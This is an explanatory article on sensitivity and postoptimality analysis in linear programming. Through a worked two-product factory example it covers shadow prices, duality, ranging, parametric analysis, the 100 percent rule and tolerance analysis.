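# Sensitivity and postoptimality analysis for optimal solutions that depend on fragile data

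## What is postoptimality analysis, and why can an optimal plan hinge on a few numbers?

Postoptimality analysis, also called sensitivity analysis, is the study of how the optimal solution to a planning problem would change if its input data were different. It starts after a computer has found the best plan for a given set of figures. Many of those figures are estimates, so a planner has reason to ask which of them the plan depends on, and how closely.

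The plan comes from an optimization model, which has four parts. The decisions are the quantities to be chosen, such as how many units of each product to make. The objective is the quantity to maximize or minimize, usually a profit or a cost. The constraints are the limits the plan must satisfy. The data are the numbers used in the objective and constraints, such as profit per unit, hours per unit and hours available. A program called a solver then searches the plans that satisfy the constraints for the one with the best objective value. *It Was a Magical Box* (Lawless, Schoeffer and Udell, 2025) gives the example of a company that must decide which warehouses to open and how to route its deliveries at the lowest cost, and notes that solvers now handle problems with millions of variables and constraints.

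The mathematics treats the data as exact. Jensen and Bard write in *Sensitivity Analysis* that this assumption rarely holds, because analysts estimate most of the numbers from past records or measurements. Jensen and Bard consider the figures for what each product consumes more reliable than prices and demands, which change with the market. Lawless and colleagues interviewed 15 practitioners, in fields from agriculture to defence, who described data that were messy, sparse or incomplete. Checking the data has therefore become routine. *Sensitivity Analysis and Uncertainty in Linear Programming* reports that most studies of this kind include a postoptimality investigation, and that most commercial solvers print one in their standard output.

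### A factory with two products

A linear program (LP) is an optimization problem whose objective and constraints are all linear: each one multiplies the decisions by fixed numbers and adds up the results, with no squares and no products of two decisions. Take a factory that makes x units of one product and y units of another each week. A unit of x earns $3 and needs two machine hours and one labour hour. A unit of y earns $2 and needs one hour of each kind. The factory has 100 machine hours and 80 labour hours, and its customers will buy at most 40 units of x. The problem is then:

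- maximize 3x + 2y
- subject to 2x + y ≤ 100 (machine hours)
- x + y ≤ 80 (labour hours)
- x ≤ 40 (demand)
- x, y ≥ 0

The best plan is x = 20 and y = 60, for a profit of $180. The profit 3x + 2y equals (2x + y) + (x + y), which is machine hours used plus labour hours used. That total cannot exceed 100 + 80 = 180, and this plan reaches 180 because it uses every available hour of both kinds.

Product x has the higher profit but gets the smaller share of the output because each unit uses twice as many machine hours as a unit of y. IBM's *An Introduction to Linear Programming* (1964), a manual for early business users, describes a milder case in which a machine shop makes more of its more profitable model than of the other, but still does best by making some of both because the mixture uses the machines better.

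### Why the optimum sits at a corner

Each of the factory's plans is a point on a graph, with x on the horizontal axis and y on the vertical axis. Each constraint is a straight line with the permitted plans on one side of it, and together the lines enclose a five-sided area, the feasible region. Plans that earn the same profit also lie on a straight line. The $120 line, for instance, runs from 40 units of x and no y to 60 units of y and no x. A higher profit shifts this line outward without turning it, and the best plan lies on the last line that still touches the region. Because the region has straight sides, that line touches it either at a single corner or along a whole side. If it touches along a side, every plan on that side is equally good, including the two corners.

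The slopes determine which corner is optimal. Along a profit line, y falls by 1.5 units for each extra unit of x. It falls by 2 along the machine-hours side of the region and by 1 along the labour-hours side. Since 1.5 lies between 1 and 2, the highest profit line that reaches the region touches it where those two sides meet, at x = 20 and y = 60.

Suppose the profit on x is $3.90 instead of $3. The profit line tilts to a slope of 1.95, still shallower than the machine-hours side, and the best plan does not change. At $4.10 the slope is 2.05, and the best plan jumps to the next corner, x = 40 and y = 20. A difference of 20 cents in one recorded number doubles the output of x and cuts the output of y by two thirds. At exactly $4 the two corners tie, along with every plan on the side between them. Because the region has straight sides, the best plan either stays where it is or jumps as the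 line tilts, whereas on a smoothly curved boundary each small tilt would move it a small distance.

In an example from IBM, some numbers matter much more than others. A manufacturer of hex nuts, screws and bolts does best by making only nuts and screws. The profit on a pound of nuts could fall from $3 almost to nothing without changing that choice, but a fall of about 9% in the profit on screws would call for a different plan. Practitioners see this sensitivity on a larger scale. Brown and Rosenthal (2008) drew on hundreds of consulting projects for *Optimization Tradecraft*, where they write that optimization has a well-earned reputation for turning small changes in inputs into "breathtaking changes in advice". They also point out that a problem sometimes has many nearly optimal plans, which makes these changes less serious. For example, when x earns $4.10, the new plan brings in $204 and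 the old one $202.

### Slack, binding constraints and the basis

Solvers find the best corner by algebra, and the algebra supplies the vocabulary for everything that follows. The usual procedure is the simplex method, which first turns each inequality into an equation by adding a slack, a variable that measures how much of a limit the plan leaves unused. Like the other variables, a slack cannot be negative. For the factory:

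- 2x + y + s₁ = 100
- x + y + s₂ = 80
- x + s₃ = 40

Three equations in five unknowns have infinitely many solutions. At a corner, the simplex method sets two of the five variables to zero and solves the equations for the other three. The variables it solves for, which can include slacks, are called the basis.

| Corner (x, y) | Profit | Set to zero | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (0, 0) | $0 | x, y | s₁, s₂, s₃ |
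| (40, 0) | $120 | y, s₃ | x, s₁, s₂ |
| (40, 20) | $160 | s₁, s₃ | x, y, s₂ |
| (20, 60) | $180 | s₁, s₂ | x, y, s₃ |
| (0, 80) | $160 | x, s₂ | y, s₁, s₃ |

The simplex method moves from one corner to a neighbouring one, swapping one variable in the basis at each step, and stops when no swap would raise the profit. If it starts from (0, 0) and brings in x first, it passes through profits of $120 and $160 before it reaches $180.

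A constraint is binding when the plan reaches its limit and leaves no slack. At the factory's optimum, both kinds of hours are binding. Demand is not, since the plan makes 20 units of x and customers would take 40. An optimal plan can depend on a few numbers largely because the binding constraints alone determine the corner, x = 20 and y = 60, where 2x + y = 100 meets x + y = 80. The demand figure appears in neither equation, so even if it is badly wrong, the best plan stays the same as long as true demand is at least 20. An error of a few machine hours, however, changes the quantities.

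The algebra also tends to concentrate plans in a few activities. IBM explains that an optimal plan at a corner never has more nonzero activities than the problem has constraints, so a firm with ten possible products and only two constraints would make at most two of them. If that looks absurd to someone who knows the business, IBM advises, the model is probably missing a constraint, such as a limit on what the market will buy.

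### Three questions about a change in the data

Asking whether a solution is sensitive can mean asking any of three questions about a change in the data. The first is whether the optimal value, meaning the best achievable profit, would change. The second is whether the optimal plan would change. The third is how the nominal solution, the plan that is optimal for the recorded data, would perform if the data turned out to be different, given that it has already been chosen and is perhaps under way. IBM raised the first two questions together in 1964. The third is closer to the concern of Brown and Rosenthal, who look for a single plan that performs acceptably in every future the client takes seriously.

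The answers come apart even in the factory.

| Change in the data | New optimal plan | New optimal profit | Old plan (20, 60) on the new data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Profit on x falls from $3 to $2.50 | (20, 60) | $170 | $170 |
| Profit on x rises from $3 to $4.10 | (40, 20) | $204 | $202 |
| Profit on x falls from $3 to $1 | (0, 80) | $160 | $140 |
| Machine hours fall from 100 to 95 | (15, 65) | $175 | impossible |
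| Demand limit rises from 40 to 50 | (20, 60) | $180 | $180 |

If the profit on x falls to $2.50, the factory earns less, but its current plan is still optimal. If the profit rises to $4.10, a different plan becomes optimal, but keeping the old one would forgo only $2. Losing five machine hours lowers the best achievable profit by less than 3%, but the factory can no longer carry out the old plan, which needs 100 machine hours.

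That loss of machine hours also shows that a plan can change in two senses. The quantities move from (20, 60) to (15, 65), but the basis stays the same because the factory still makes both products, uses all its hours and leaves some demand unmet. Much of the standard theory tracks changes of basis, so a solution reported as "unchanged" may still have quite different quantities.

### Why optimizers pick out errors

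Mistakes in the data do more harm than their size suggests, because an optimizer chooses the plan with the highest recorded value, and that value may be high because of a mistake. Suppose a clerk records the profit on x as $5 when it is really $3. The solver selects (40, 20) and predicts $240, but the factory earns $160. If the clerk instead records $1, the solver drops x and selects (0, 80), and the factory earns the predicted $160. Both mistakes cost $20 against the true optimum of $180, but only the first produces a false prediction, since the second removes x from the plan. An exploited error is a mistake that makes a solution look better than it is and so leads the optimizer to select it. The effect does not require carelessness. *The optimizer's curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that the option with the highest estimate should be expected to fall short of that estimate even when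 the estimates are unbiased. The solver gives no warning because, as Brown and Rosenthal remark, it has no way to tell that its data are bogus.

### Origins and tools

The study of changing data is nearly as old as linear programming. George Dantzig devised the simplex method in 1947 for planning in the US Air Force, and RAND's page *Alan Sussmann Manne* lists a 1953 paper by that economist called *Notes on Parametric Linear Programming*. Holder (2010), in *Parametric LP Analysis*, traces the subject to work in the mid-1950s by Thomas Saaty, Harlan Mills and Saul Gass, who was then at the Air Force's Computation Division. Saaty and Gass (1954), in *Parametric Objective Function (Part 1)*, let the coefficients of the objective depend on a single parameter and used the simplex method to find every optimal solution as the parameter changes. They found that, leaving aside a special case called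 degeneracy, each solution is optimal over one interval of the parameter and neighbouring intervals share a single point. The factory follows this pattern. As the profit on x rises, (20, 60) is optimal up to $4 and (40, 20) is optimal from $4 onward. Gass and Saaty (1955), in *The computational algorithm for the parametric objective function*, applied the idea to problems with two objectives, where the parameter is the relative weight on each. A companion paper, *Parametric Objective Function (Part 2)*, outlined the extension to several parameters.

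One reason to want such methods was to save computer time. In 1964 IBM warned that changing a number and solving the whole problem again might take considerable machine time, and recommended techniques that calculate the effects of a change from the existing solution.

Usage of the names has never quite settled. Vanderbei, in *Sensitivity and Parametric Analyses*, treats "sensitivity analysis" and "postoptimality analysis" as synonyms for asking how far the data can change before the basis does, and keeps parametric analysis separate. Jensen and Bard use "postoptimality" as the more general heading. In the broad sense the subject has four main tools:

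- A shadow price is the change in the optimal value per unit change in a constraint's right-hand side, such as the 100 machine hours.
- Ranging finds the interval over which one number can vary, with all the others fixed, before the optimal basis changes.
- Parametric analysis traces the optimal solution and value as one parameter moves continuously over a wide interval, through as many changes of basis as it meets.
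- Scenario testing holds a plan fixed and computes how it performs under several alternative sets of data.

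## What does a shadow price measure?

With 101 machine hours instead of 100, the factory's best profit would be $181 instead of $180, so the shadow price of machine hours is $1. An analyst could find this by changing the number of hours and solving again, but the simplex method already computes the shadow price of every constraint when it solves the original problem. These prices are the solution of a second linear program, the dual, which has one variable for each constraint of the original.

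### Prices from the dual problem

Adding the two hours constraints gave a ceiling of $180 on the factory's profit, but other combinations give other ceilings. For example, doubling the machine-hours constraint gives 4x + 2y ≤ 200. Because 4x + 2y is never less than the profit 3x + 2y, no plan can earn more than $200, which is a less useful ceiling than $180. The dual problem is to find the lowest ceiling that can be obtained by combining the constraints in this way.

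Multiply the machine-hours constraint by u, the labour-hours constraint by v and the demand constraint by w, with none of the three negative, and add the results:

- (2u + v + w)x + (u + v)y ≤ 100u + 80v + 40w

The left side is at least as large as the profit if the coefficient of x is at least 3 and the coefficient of y is at least 2. The right side is then a ceiling on profit, and the dual makes it as low as possible:

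- minimize 100u + 80v + 40w
- subject to 2u + v + w ≥ 3 (product x)
- u + v ≥ 2 (product y)
- u, v, w ≥ 0

The multipliers are in dollars per hour or per unit of demand, so they behave like prices. An outsider might offer to rent all the factory's hours and buy its access to the customers for x. The manager would refuse any offer that paid less for a product's inputs than the product earns, so the outsider would look for the smallest total bill the manager would accept. McCarl and Spreen (2020), in *Duality in Linear Programming*, describe the resulting prices as the imputed value of each resource. Nobody charges these prices; they follow from what the factory could earn with a little more of each input.

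### Why the lowest ceiling equals the highest profit

Every set of multipliers that satisfies the dual constraints gives a valid ceiling, which is called weak duality. Strong duality is the less obvious fact that, whenever a linear program has an optimal solution, the lowest ceiling equals the best value. Iancu (2025) proves this in *Linear Optimization Duality* using the geometry of the optimal corner. The direction in which profit rises fastest must be a combination, with no negative weights, of the directions in which the binding constraints block movement. Otherwise some small step would raise the profit without violating any constraint.

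For the factory, profit rises fastest in the direction (3, 2). The limit on machine hours blocks movement in the direction (2, 1), the limit on labour hours blocks movement in the direction (1, 1), and (3, 2) = 1 × (2, 1) + 1 × (1, 1). The weights, 1 and 1, are the shadow prices. At the corner (40, 20), where machine hours and demand are binding, the same calculation gives (3, 2) = 2 × (2, 1) − 1 × (1, 0). The weight on demand is negative, so this corner is not optimal. Making one less unit of x frees two machine hours, enough to make two more units of y, and raises profit by $1.

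The prices can also come straight from the plan. The gap between any ceiling and the profit of any plan is the sum of five terms:

- u × unused machine hours
- v × unused labour hours
- w × unmet demand
- x × (2u + v + w − 3)
- y × (u + v − 2)

No term can be negative, and strong duality makes the gap zero at the optimum, so every term must be zero. This condition is called complementary slackness. The optimal plan leaves 20 units of demand unmet, so w = 0. It makes some of x, so 2u + v = 3, and some of y, so u + v = 2. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives u = 1, so v = 1. As a check, 100 × 1 + 80 × 1 = 180.

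### Reduced costs

The bracketed expressions in the last two terms are the reduced costs of x and y. A product's reduced cost is the value of one unit's inputs at shadow prices, minus the profit on that unit. It is zero for a product in the plan, because the product earns exactly what its inputs are worth. It is usually positive for a product outside the plan, and Jensen and Bard interpret it as the opportunity cost of making that product.

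Suppose the factory considers a third product that earns $2.50 and needs one machine hour and two labour hours. Its inputs are worth $3, so its reduced cost is $0.50. Making one unit leaves 99 machine hours and 78 labour hours for the other two products, which changes their quantities to 21 and 57. Total profit is then $179.50, $0.50 less than before. The product would have to earn at least $3 to be worth making.

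Some software reports reduced costs with the opposite sign. AIMMS (2018), a maker of optimization software, describes a snack producer whose profit on Mexican chips falls from $1.50 to $0.50 a kilogram. The optimal plan then drops the chips and their reported reduced cost is −0.5, so the profit must rise by at least $0.50 a kilogram before production resumes.

### What an extra unit is worth paying for

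A shadow price is easy to misread as the most the factory should pay for an extra hour. That is right only if the profit figures leave the cost of the hour out. If the $3 and $2 are already net of wages of $15 an hour, an extra labour hour is worth $16, the usual wage plus the shadow price. Jensen and Bard make this point with a refinery that buys up to 50,000 barrels of crude oil a day at $22.65 a barrel, where raising the limit by one barrel would cut total cost by $2.17. The refinery should pay up to $24.82 for an extra barrel, since the $2.17 is a premium over the usual price. (Their notes print $25.82, a slip in the addition.)

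### How far the price holds

The $1 price of machine hours holds as long as the basis, which is x, y and the demand slack, remains optimal. Changing the hours does not affect the dual constraints, so the only thing that can go wrong is that a variable in the basis becomes negative. Let the factory have 100 + t machine hours. Solving 2x + y = 100 + t and x + y = 80 gives:

- x = 20 + t, which stays non-negative while t ≥ −20
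- y = 60 − t, which stays non-negative while t ≤ 60
- unmet demand = 20 − t, which stays non-negative while t ≤ 20

The tightest limits are −20 and 20, so the price holds from 80 to 120 machine hours. Inside that range the profit is 3(20 + t) + 2(60 − t) = 180 + t, which again gives $1 an hour.

With 80 + s labour hours, x is 20 − s, y is 60 + 2s and unmet demand is 20 + s. All three stay non-negative for s between −20 and 20, so the shadow price of labour stays the same from 60 to 100 hours. The shadow price of demand stays at zero for any demand limit of 20 or more. Solvers do the same for larger problems by finding how fast each basic variable changes with the right-hand side and reporting where the first one reaches zero.

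These ranges assume that only one right-hand side changes. Arsham's *Construction of General Sensitivity Regions* replaces the separate intervals with a region of joint changes. In the factory, changing machine hours by t and labour hours by s gives x = 20 + t − s, y = 60 − t + 2s and unmet demand of 20 − t + s. If both rise by 30, the basis stays optimal and profit rises by the predicted $60, even though 130 machine hours is outside the range for machine hours alone. If machine hours rise by 15 and labour hours fall by 15, each stays inside its own range, but the formula gives x = 50, above the demand limit of 40. Based on the shadow prices, profit should not change, but the best profit falls to $170.

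### The value curve for machine hours

The shadow price changes outside its range. The table shows how it changes as the factory's machine hours, M, increase from zero, with labour hours fixed at 80 and the demand limit at 40.

| Machine hours | Best plan (x, y) | Best profit | Machine-hour price | Labour-hour price | Demand price |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 to 80 | (0, M) | 2M | $2 | $0 | $0 |
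| 80 to 120 | (M − 80, 160 − M) | M + 80 | $1 | $1 | $0 |
| Above 120 | (40, 40) | $200 | $0 | $2 | $1 |

Below 80 machine hours, machine time is the only scarce input. Product y earns $2 per machine hour and x only $1.50, so the factory makes only y. At 80 hours labour also runs out, and each extra machine hour then lets the factory replace one unit of y with one of x, for a gain of $1. At 120 hours the factory has met all the demand for x and has no labour to make more y, so further machine hours earn nothing.

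The slopes fall from 2 to 1 to 0, so the curve is concave. One reason is that plans can be mixed. If one plan works with 60 hours and another with 140, the average of the two works with 100 and earns their average profit, so the best profit at 100 hours is at least that high. Here the best profits at 60 and 140 hours are $120 and $200, which average $160, and the best profit at 100 hours is $180.

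Duality gives the same result. The dual constraints do not contain the primal's right-hand sides, so the dual has the same four corners for every value of M. These corners give upper bounds on profit of 2M, M + 80, 200 and 240. The best profit at any M is the lowest of these bounds, and the lowest of several straight lines is always concave, so the best profit is concave in M. Iancu proves the corresponding result for minimization, where the optimal cost is the highest of several lines and is therefore convex.

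Because of concavity, extrapolating from a shadow price can overestimate profit whether the constraint is loosened or tightened. Extending the $1 price from 100 hours to 140 predicts a profit of $220, but the true figure is $200. Extending it down to 60 hours predicts $140, but the true figure is $120. Boyd and Vandenberghe conclude in *Convex Optimization* that a large price guarantees a heavy loss if the constraint tightens much, while a small price guarantees only that loosening the constraint will not help much. Tightening a constraint with a small price can still reduce profit. For example, the demand limit has a price of zero, so raising it can never increase profit, but cutting it to 10 units would lower the best profit to $170.

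The plan can also change substantially while the price stays constant. As machine hours rise from 80 to 120, the price stays at $1 and the basis stays the same, but output goes from 80 units of y and no x to 40 units of each. Istace, Derval and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing changes in optimal variables in linear programming with uncertain parameters*, argue for studying the decisions as well as the optimal value because a manager has to carry out the decisions. They show that when a right-hand side changes, the decisions change continuously but the prices can jump. In the factory, the quantities of x and y don't jump at 80 or 120 hours, but the price of a machine hour drops by $1 at each.

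### Lagrange multipliers and the envelope theorem

Shadow prices are a special case of Lagrange multipliers, which measure the same thing when the objective or the constraints are nonlinear. Lagrange's method adds each constraint to the objective, weighted by a multiplier, and then searches for a plan and multipliers at which no small change in the plan improves the total. Complementary slackness still applies, so a constraint with room to spare has a multiplier of zero.

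A workshop divides 125 hours between two products with diminishing returns. The first earns 20√a dollars and the second earns 10√b, where a and b are the hours spent on each. The best division equalizes what the last hour earns on each product, so 10/√a = 5/√b, which gives a = 100 and b = 25. The profit is $250, and the last hour earns $1 on either product, which is the multiplier. With H hours the best profit is 50√(H/5), whose slope at 125 hours is also 1. By 180 hours the slope has fallen to about 0.83. The workshop's shadow price changes with every hour, unlike the linear factory's, which holds over a range of 40 hours.

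The envelope theorem explains why the multiplier gives the right slope even though the analyst ignores how the plan adjusts. It states that the derivative of the optimal value with respect to a number in the data equals the direct effect of changing that number, with the decisions held at their optimal levels. The analyst can ignore small adjustments to the decisions because, at an optimum, they don't change the value to first order. If the workshop gets a 126th hour, it can divide the hour in the best way, give it all to the first product or give it all to the second, and the resulting profits differ by less than a cent. The theorem also covers coefficients of the objective. One more cent of profit on each unit of x is worth 20 cents to the factory, because the plan makes 20 units.

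Milgrom and Segal (2002), in *Envelope Theorems for Arbitrary Choice Sets*, showed that the formula needs no convexity or other special structure in the set of choices. It holds wherever the optimal value has a derivative, even if the optimal plan is not unique. If x earned exactly $4, all the plans along one side of the feasible region would be equally good, but an extra machine hour would still be worth $2.

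Whether the derivative exists is a separate matter. At 80 and 120 machine hours the factory's curve has a kink, with one slope on the left and another on the right, and a solver may find several shadow prices for the same corner. Pacaud (2025), in *Sensitivity analysis for parametric nonlinear programming*, reviews three conditions, due to Fiacco, that together rule out such kinks and give the decisions themselves a derivative:

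- Every small permitted move away from the solution makes the objective worse, by at least some multiple of the squared distance. This makes the solution locally unique.
- The directions that the binding constraints block are linearly independent, so none is a combination of the others. This makes the multipliers unique.
- Every binding constraint has a positive multiplier. A small change in the data then cannot make it stop binding.

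Under these conditions, the binding constraints behave like equations near the solution, and ordinary calculus gives the rates of change. The factory meets all three conditions at 100 machine hours. At 120 hours it fails the second, because machine hours, labour hours and demand all bind at one corner, and three directions in a plane cannot be independent. Later work relaxed the conditions. Pacaud notes that if only the third fails, a slightly stronger version of the first is enough for the solution to have a definite rate of change in each direction, though the rates for an increase and a decrease may differ.

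### Which number to check first

An analyst who distrusts the data can use shadow prices to decide which right-hand sides to check first. The lecture slides *Duality and sensitivity analysis* (2021) describe the main purpose of sensitivity analysis as identifying the parameters that need especially careful estimates. AIMMS advises particular care when a shadow price is large relative to the others and the corresponding right-hand side is uncertain, and suggests solving the model again with altered data to see the exact effect. In the factory, a one-hour error in either kind of hours changes the maximum profit by $1, while a small error in the demand limit does not affect it, so the hours deserve checking first.

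Shadow prices in different units need to be converted before they are compared. Recording machine time in minutes would cut its price from $1 to less than 2 cents, but the profit would depend on machine time just as much. A more serious limitation is that a shadow price doesn't show how wrong the number it applies to is likely to be. Machine hours and labour hours both have a price of $1. If the machine figure comes from a maintenance log and is accurate to within 2 hours, while the labour figure is a forecast that could be off by 15, the amounts at stake are about $2 and $15. The analyst has to estimate those errors from where the numbers came from. *Linear programming sensitivity measured by the optimal value worst-case analysis* (2023) includes them in the calculation by giving each number its own size of perturbation and studying the worst optimal value that can result.

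Even with the error sizes added, the calculation assumes the factory learns the true figure in time to make a new plan. If the factory has already begun work on 20 units of x and 60 of y when it learns that the machines have 95 hours, the loss could be more than $5.

A large error can also make the wrong figure look unimportant, because the solver calculates the shadow price from that figure. Suppose a clerk enters 1,000 machine hours instead of 100. The solver returns a plan to make 40 units of each product, with a predicted $200, but the plan needs 120 machine hours and the factory has only 100. Because machine time appears plentiful, its shadow price is zero, and the reported range allows the recorded hours to fall by 880 before that price changes. An analyst who checked the right-hand sides in order of shadow price, highest first, would start with labour hours, at $2, and check machine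 hours last.

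## How far can the data move before the plan changes?

Solvers report ranges for the profit figures as well as for the hours. A change in profit does not affect which plans are possible, so (20, 60) stays available, and the only question is whether another corner would earn more. The dual conditions answer it. Let a unit of x earn p dollars and a unit of y earn q dollars. The plan makes both products and leaves some demand for x unmet, so the prices of machine hours (u) and labour hours (v) must satisfy:

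- 2u + v = p
- u + v = q

The solution is u = p − q and v = 2q − p. The plan is optimal as long as neither price is negative, that is, as long as p lies between q and 2q. If y earns $2, the profit on x can be anything from $2 to $4. If x earns $3, the profit on y can be anything from $1.50 to $3.

Each end of the range also shows what the next plan would be. When x earns $4, the price of labour falls to zero, so the factory loses nothing by leaving some labour idle. Above $4 it gains by leaving labour idle, and the best plan becomes (40, 20), which uses only 60 of the 80 labour hours. When x earns $2, the price of machine hours falls to zero. Below $2 the best plan is to make 80 units of y and leave 20 machine hours idle.

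For larger problems, solvers apply the same test to the reduced costs. Changing the profit on a product in the plan can affect the reduced cost of every variable outside the basis, including the slacks, and the range ends where the first of these reaches zero. For a product outside the plan, only its own reduced cost changes. The third product considered earlier earns $2.50 and uses inputs worth $3, so the plan stays optimal as long as that product's profit is no more than $3. Jensen and Bard note that most commercial programs also report how much of such a product could enter the plan before the basis changes, which here is 20 units. At a profit of exactly $3, the factory could make any amount up to 20 units without affecting its total profit.

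### Tracing the plan as one profit rises

Parametric analysis continues past the first change of basis, where ranging stops. The table shows how the factory's plan changes as the profit on x rises and the profit on y stays at $2.

| Profit on x | Best plan (x, y) | Best profit | Machine-hour price | Labour-hour price | Demand price |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Up to $2 | (0, 80) | 160 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
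| $2 to $4 | (20, 60) | 20p + 120 | p − 2 | 4 − p | 0 |
| Above $4 | (40, 20) | 40p + 40 | 2 | 0 | p − 4 |

The plan jumps at $2 and at $4, but the best profit does not, because the old and new plans earn the same amount at those points. The shadow prices don't jump either. By contrast, when machine hours changed, the quantities moved smoothly and the shadow prices jumped.

The best profit is now a convex function, with slopes of 0, 20 and 40, because it is the highest of several straight lines, one for each corner. The lecture slides *Sensitivity Analysis for LPs* derive the matching result for minimization in the same way. Extrapolating from the current plan can therefore underestimate the new optimum but never overestimate it. When the clerk in the earlier example records $5 for x instead of $3, extrapolating from the current slope gives $220, but the solver returns $240. The recorded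 profit grows faster than the extrapolation because the optimal plan produces more x as x becomes more overvalued.

Istace and colleagues prove that the jumps disappear if the manager accepts plans slightly worse than the best. Suppose any plan within $2 of the optimum will do. When x earns $4.10, an acceptable plan can include as few as 20 units of x. The minimum is 30 units at $4.20 and 35 at $4.40. Istace and colleagues point out that any positive tolerance is enough, and that exact optimality means little when the data are uncertain. But the minimum can still rise very steeply. With a tolerance of 2 cents, it goes from 20 units to 30 as the profit on x rises from $4.001 to $4.002.

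### The parametric algorithm

The simplex method can produce such a table for any linear program in which the profits depend on one parameter:

1. Solve the problem at a starting value of the parameter.
2. Write the reduced cost of each variable outside the basis as a linear function of the parameter.
3. Increase the parameter until one of these reduced costs reaches zero. This value is a breakpoint. If none ever reaches zero, the current plan is optimal from there on, and the procedure stops.
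4. Bring that variable into the basis and increase it until another variable falls to zero and leaves. If none does, profit is unlimited beyond the breakpoint, and the procedure stops.
5. Return to step 2 with the new basis.

In the factory at p = 3, the reduced costs of idle machine hours and idle labour hours are p − 2 and 4 − p. As p rises, the second reaches zero at p = 4, so idle labour enters the basis. Each idle labour hour adds one unit of x, removes two units of y and uses up one unit of unmet demand. Unmet demand runs out first, after 20 hours, which gives the plan (40, 20). The new reduced costs are 2 and p − 4. Neither falls below zero as p rises further, so the procedure stops. To cover lower values, the analyst runs the same steps with the parameter decreasing.

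Some solvers don't use a basis. Monteiro and Mehrotra (1996), in *A general parametric analysis approach and its implication to sensitivity analysis*, replaced the basis changes with two alternating linear programs. The first finds the highest parameter value at which the current plan is still optimal. The second selects, from all the plans that tie at that value, the one that gains most from a further increase. In the factory example, the first program gives $4, and the second selects (40, 20) because it has the most x of any plan on the tied side.

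Another method needs only a solver that returns the best plan for given data. Nemesch, Ruzika and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Exact and Approximation Algorithms for Linear-Parametric Optimization Problems*, call it the Eisner–Severance method, after two researchers who developed it for dividing up database records. To cover profits on x from $0 to $6, the method first solves at both ends, which gives (0, 80) and (40, 20). Those two plans earn the same at $3, so it solves again there and finds (20, 60), which earns $20 more than either. This new plan ties with (0, 80) at $2 and with (40, 20) at $4. Solving at those two values finds nothing better, so they are the breakpoints. The search used five solves to find three plans. Nemesch and colleagues report that finding B plans generally takes between 2B − 1 and 3B − 2 solves.

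But B can be enormous. Even with one parameter, the number of optimal plans can grow exponentially with the size of the problem, and Nemesch and colleagues list shortest-path and assignment problems among the cases where it does. They also describe an algorithm for analysts who can accept a plan within a chosen percentage of the best at every parameter value. The number of plans it needs grows only polynomially, provided the solver can handle each single value efficiently.

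### Several profits at once and the 100 percent rule

If p and q both change, (20, 60) is optimal whenever q ≤ p ≤ 2q. On a graph of the two profits, this region is a wedge, and the reported ranges are the horizontal and vertical segments through (3, 2) that lie inside it. These segments don't show which combined changes keep the plan optimal. If x earns $3.90 and y earns $1.60, each profit is inside its own range, but the best plan is (40, 20), and the old one earns $14 less. If both profits double, to $6 and $4, the plan stays optimal even though each profit is outside its range, because the best plan depends only on their ratio.

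The 100 percent rule is a quick test that uses only the reported ranges. It expresses each change in profit as a fraction of the largest change the range allows in that direction. If the fractions add up to 100 percent or less, the plan is still optimal. *On the 100% rule of sensitivity analysis in linear programming* (Cai and Cai, 1997) credits the rule to a 1977 textbook by Bradley, Hax and Magnanti.

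Suppose the profit on x rises by $0.50 and the profit on y falls by $0.20. The allowed rise for x is $1, so this change uses 50 percent of it. The allowed fall for y is $0.50, so that change uses 40 percent. The total is 90 percent, so the rule guarantees that the plan stays optimal. A direct check confirms this, since 3.50 lies between 1.80 and 3.60. At these profits, though, the plan earns $178, only $2 more than (40, 20).

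The proof treats the new data as an average. Let the first profit move a fraction f₁ of the way to its limit, the second a fraction f₂, and so on, with the fractions adding up to at most 1. Now take the data sets in which one profit sits at its limit and all the others keep their original values. The plan is optimal for each of these, because that is what the limits mean, and it is optimal for the original data. The new data are a weighted average of all of them, with weights f₁, f₂ and so on for the single-change data sets and the remaining weight for the original. The optimality conditions are linear inequalities in the profits, and if several points satisfy a linear inequality, so does any weighted average of them. The plan is therefore optimal for the new data. In the example, the average is:

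0.1 × (3, 2) + 0.5 × (4, 2) + 0.4 × (3, 1.5) = (3.5, 1.8)

If a profit can move without limit in the direction of its change, that change counts as zero percent, because we can set the limit as far away as the proof requires.

A total above 100 percent does not show whether the plan changes. Doubling both profits gives a total of 500 percent and leaves the plan the same, but raising the profit on x by $0.50 and lowering the profit on y by $0.30 gives 110 percent and changes it. When the profit on x rises and the profit on y falls, the same condition, p ≤ 2q, sets both limits, so the rule is exact and the plan changes whenever the total exceeds 100 percent. When both profits rise, different conditions set the limits, and the total can go far above 100 percent without changing the plan.

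The same argument works for right-hand sides, with the basis in place of the plan. In the earlier case, 15 more machine hours and 15 fewer labour hours count for 75 percent each, 150 percent in total, and the basis did change. Changes in profits and changes in hours can each total up to 100 percent, because profits appear only in the optimality conditions and hours only in the feasibility conditions. Matrix coefficients appear in both, and not linearly, so this proof does not cover them. Cai and Cai extended the rule to changes in all the data, including the matrix.

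### One percentage for every coefficient

The 100 percent rule tests a particular change. An analyst who knows only that the profit estimates could be off by some percentage needs a guarantee that covers every combination of errors up to that size. Richard Wendell's tolerance approach, described in *The Tolerance Approach to Sensitivity Analysis in Linear Programming* (1985), finds the largest percentage by which all the chosen coefficients can be off at once, each in either direction, without changing the optimal basis.

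For the factory, let both profits be wrong by up to a fraction τ. The condition p ≥ q is hardest to meet when x is as low as possible and y as high as possible, and p ≤ 2q is hardest to meet in the opposite case:

- 3(1 − τ) ≥ 2(1 + τ), which requires τ ≤ 1/5
- 3(1 + τ) ≤ 4(1 − τ), which requires τ ≤ 1/7

The maximum tolerance is the smaller figure, 1/7 or about 14 percent. The separate ranges are much wider, allowing x to move by 33 percent in either direction and y to fall by 25 percent or rise by 50 percent. Hladík, in *Tolerance analysis in linear programming*, proves that in general the tolerance is the smallest ratio of any condition's slack to the sum of the absolute sizes of its terms. For p ≤ 2q, the slack is 4 − 3 = 1 and the terms add up to 4 + 3 = 7.

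*Using bounds on the data in linear programming* (Wendell, 1984) showed that better information about one number can raise the tolerance for the rest. If the factory knows the profit on y to within 5 cents, the tolerance for x rises from 14 percent to 30 percent. *Tolerance Sensitivity Analysis* (Wendell and Chen, 2010) gives an example with four products and a tolerance of 8.47 percent. The tolerance rises to 12.93 percent if the profit on the first product, recorded as 12, is known to lie between 11.5 and 12.5, and to 17.24 percent if it is known to be exactly 12. An analyst can use such a calculation to decide which estimate is worth improving.

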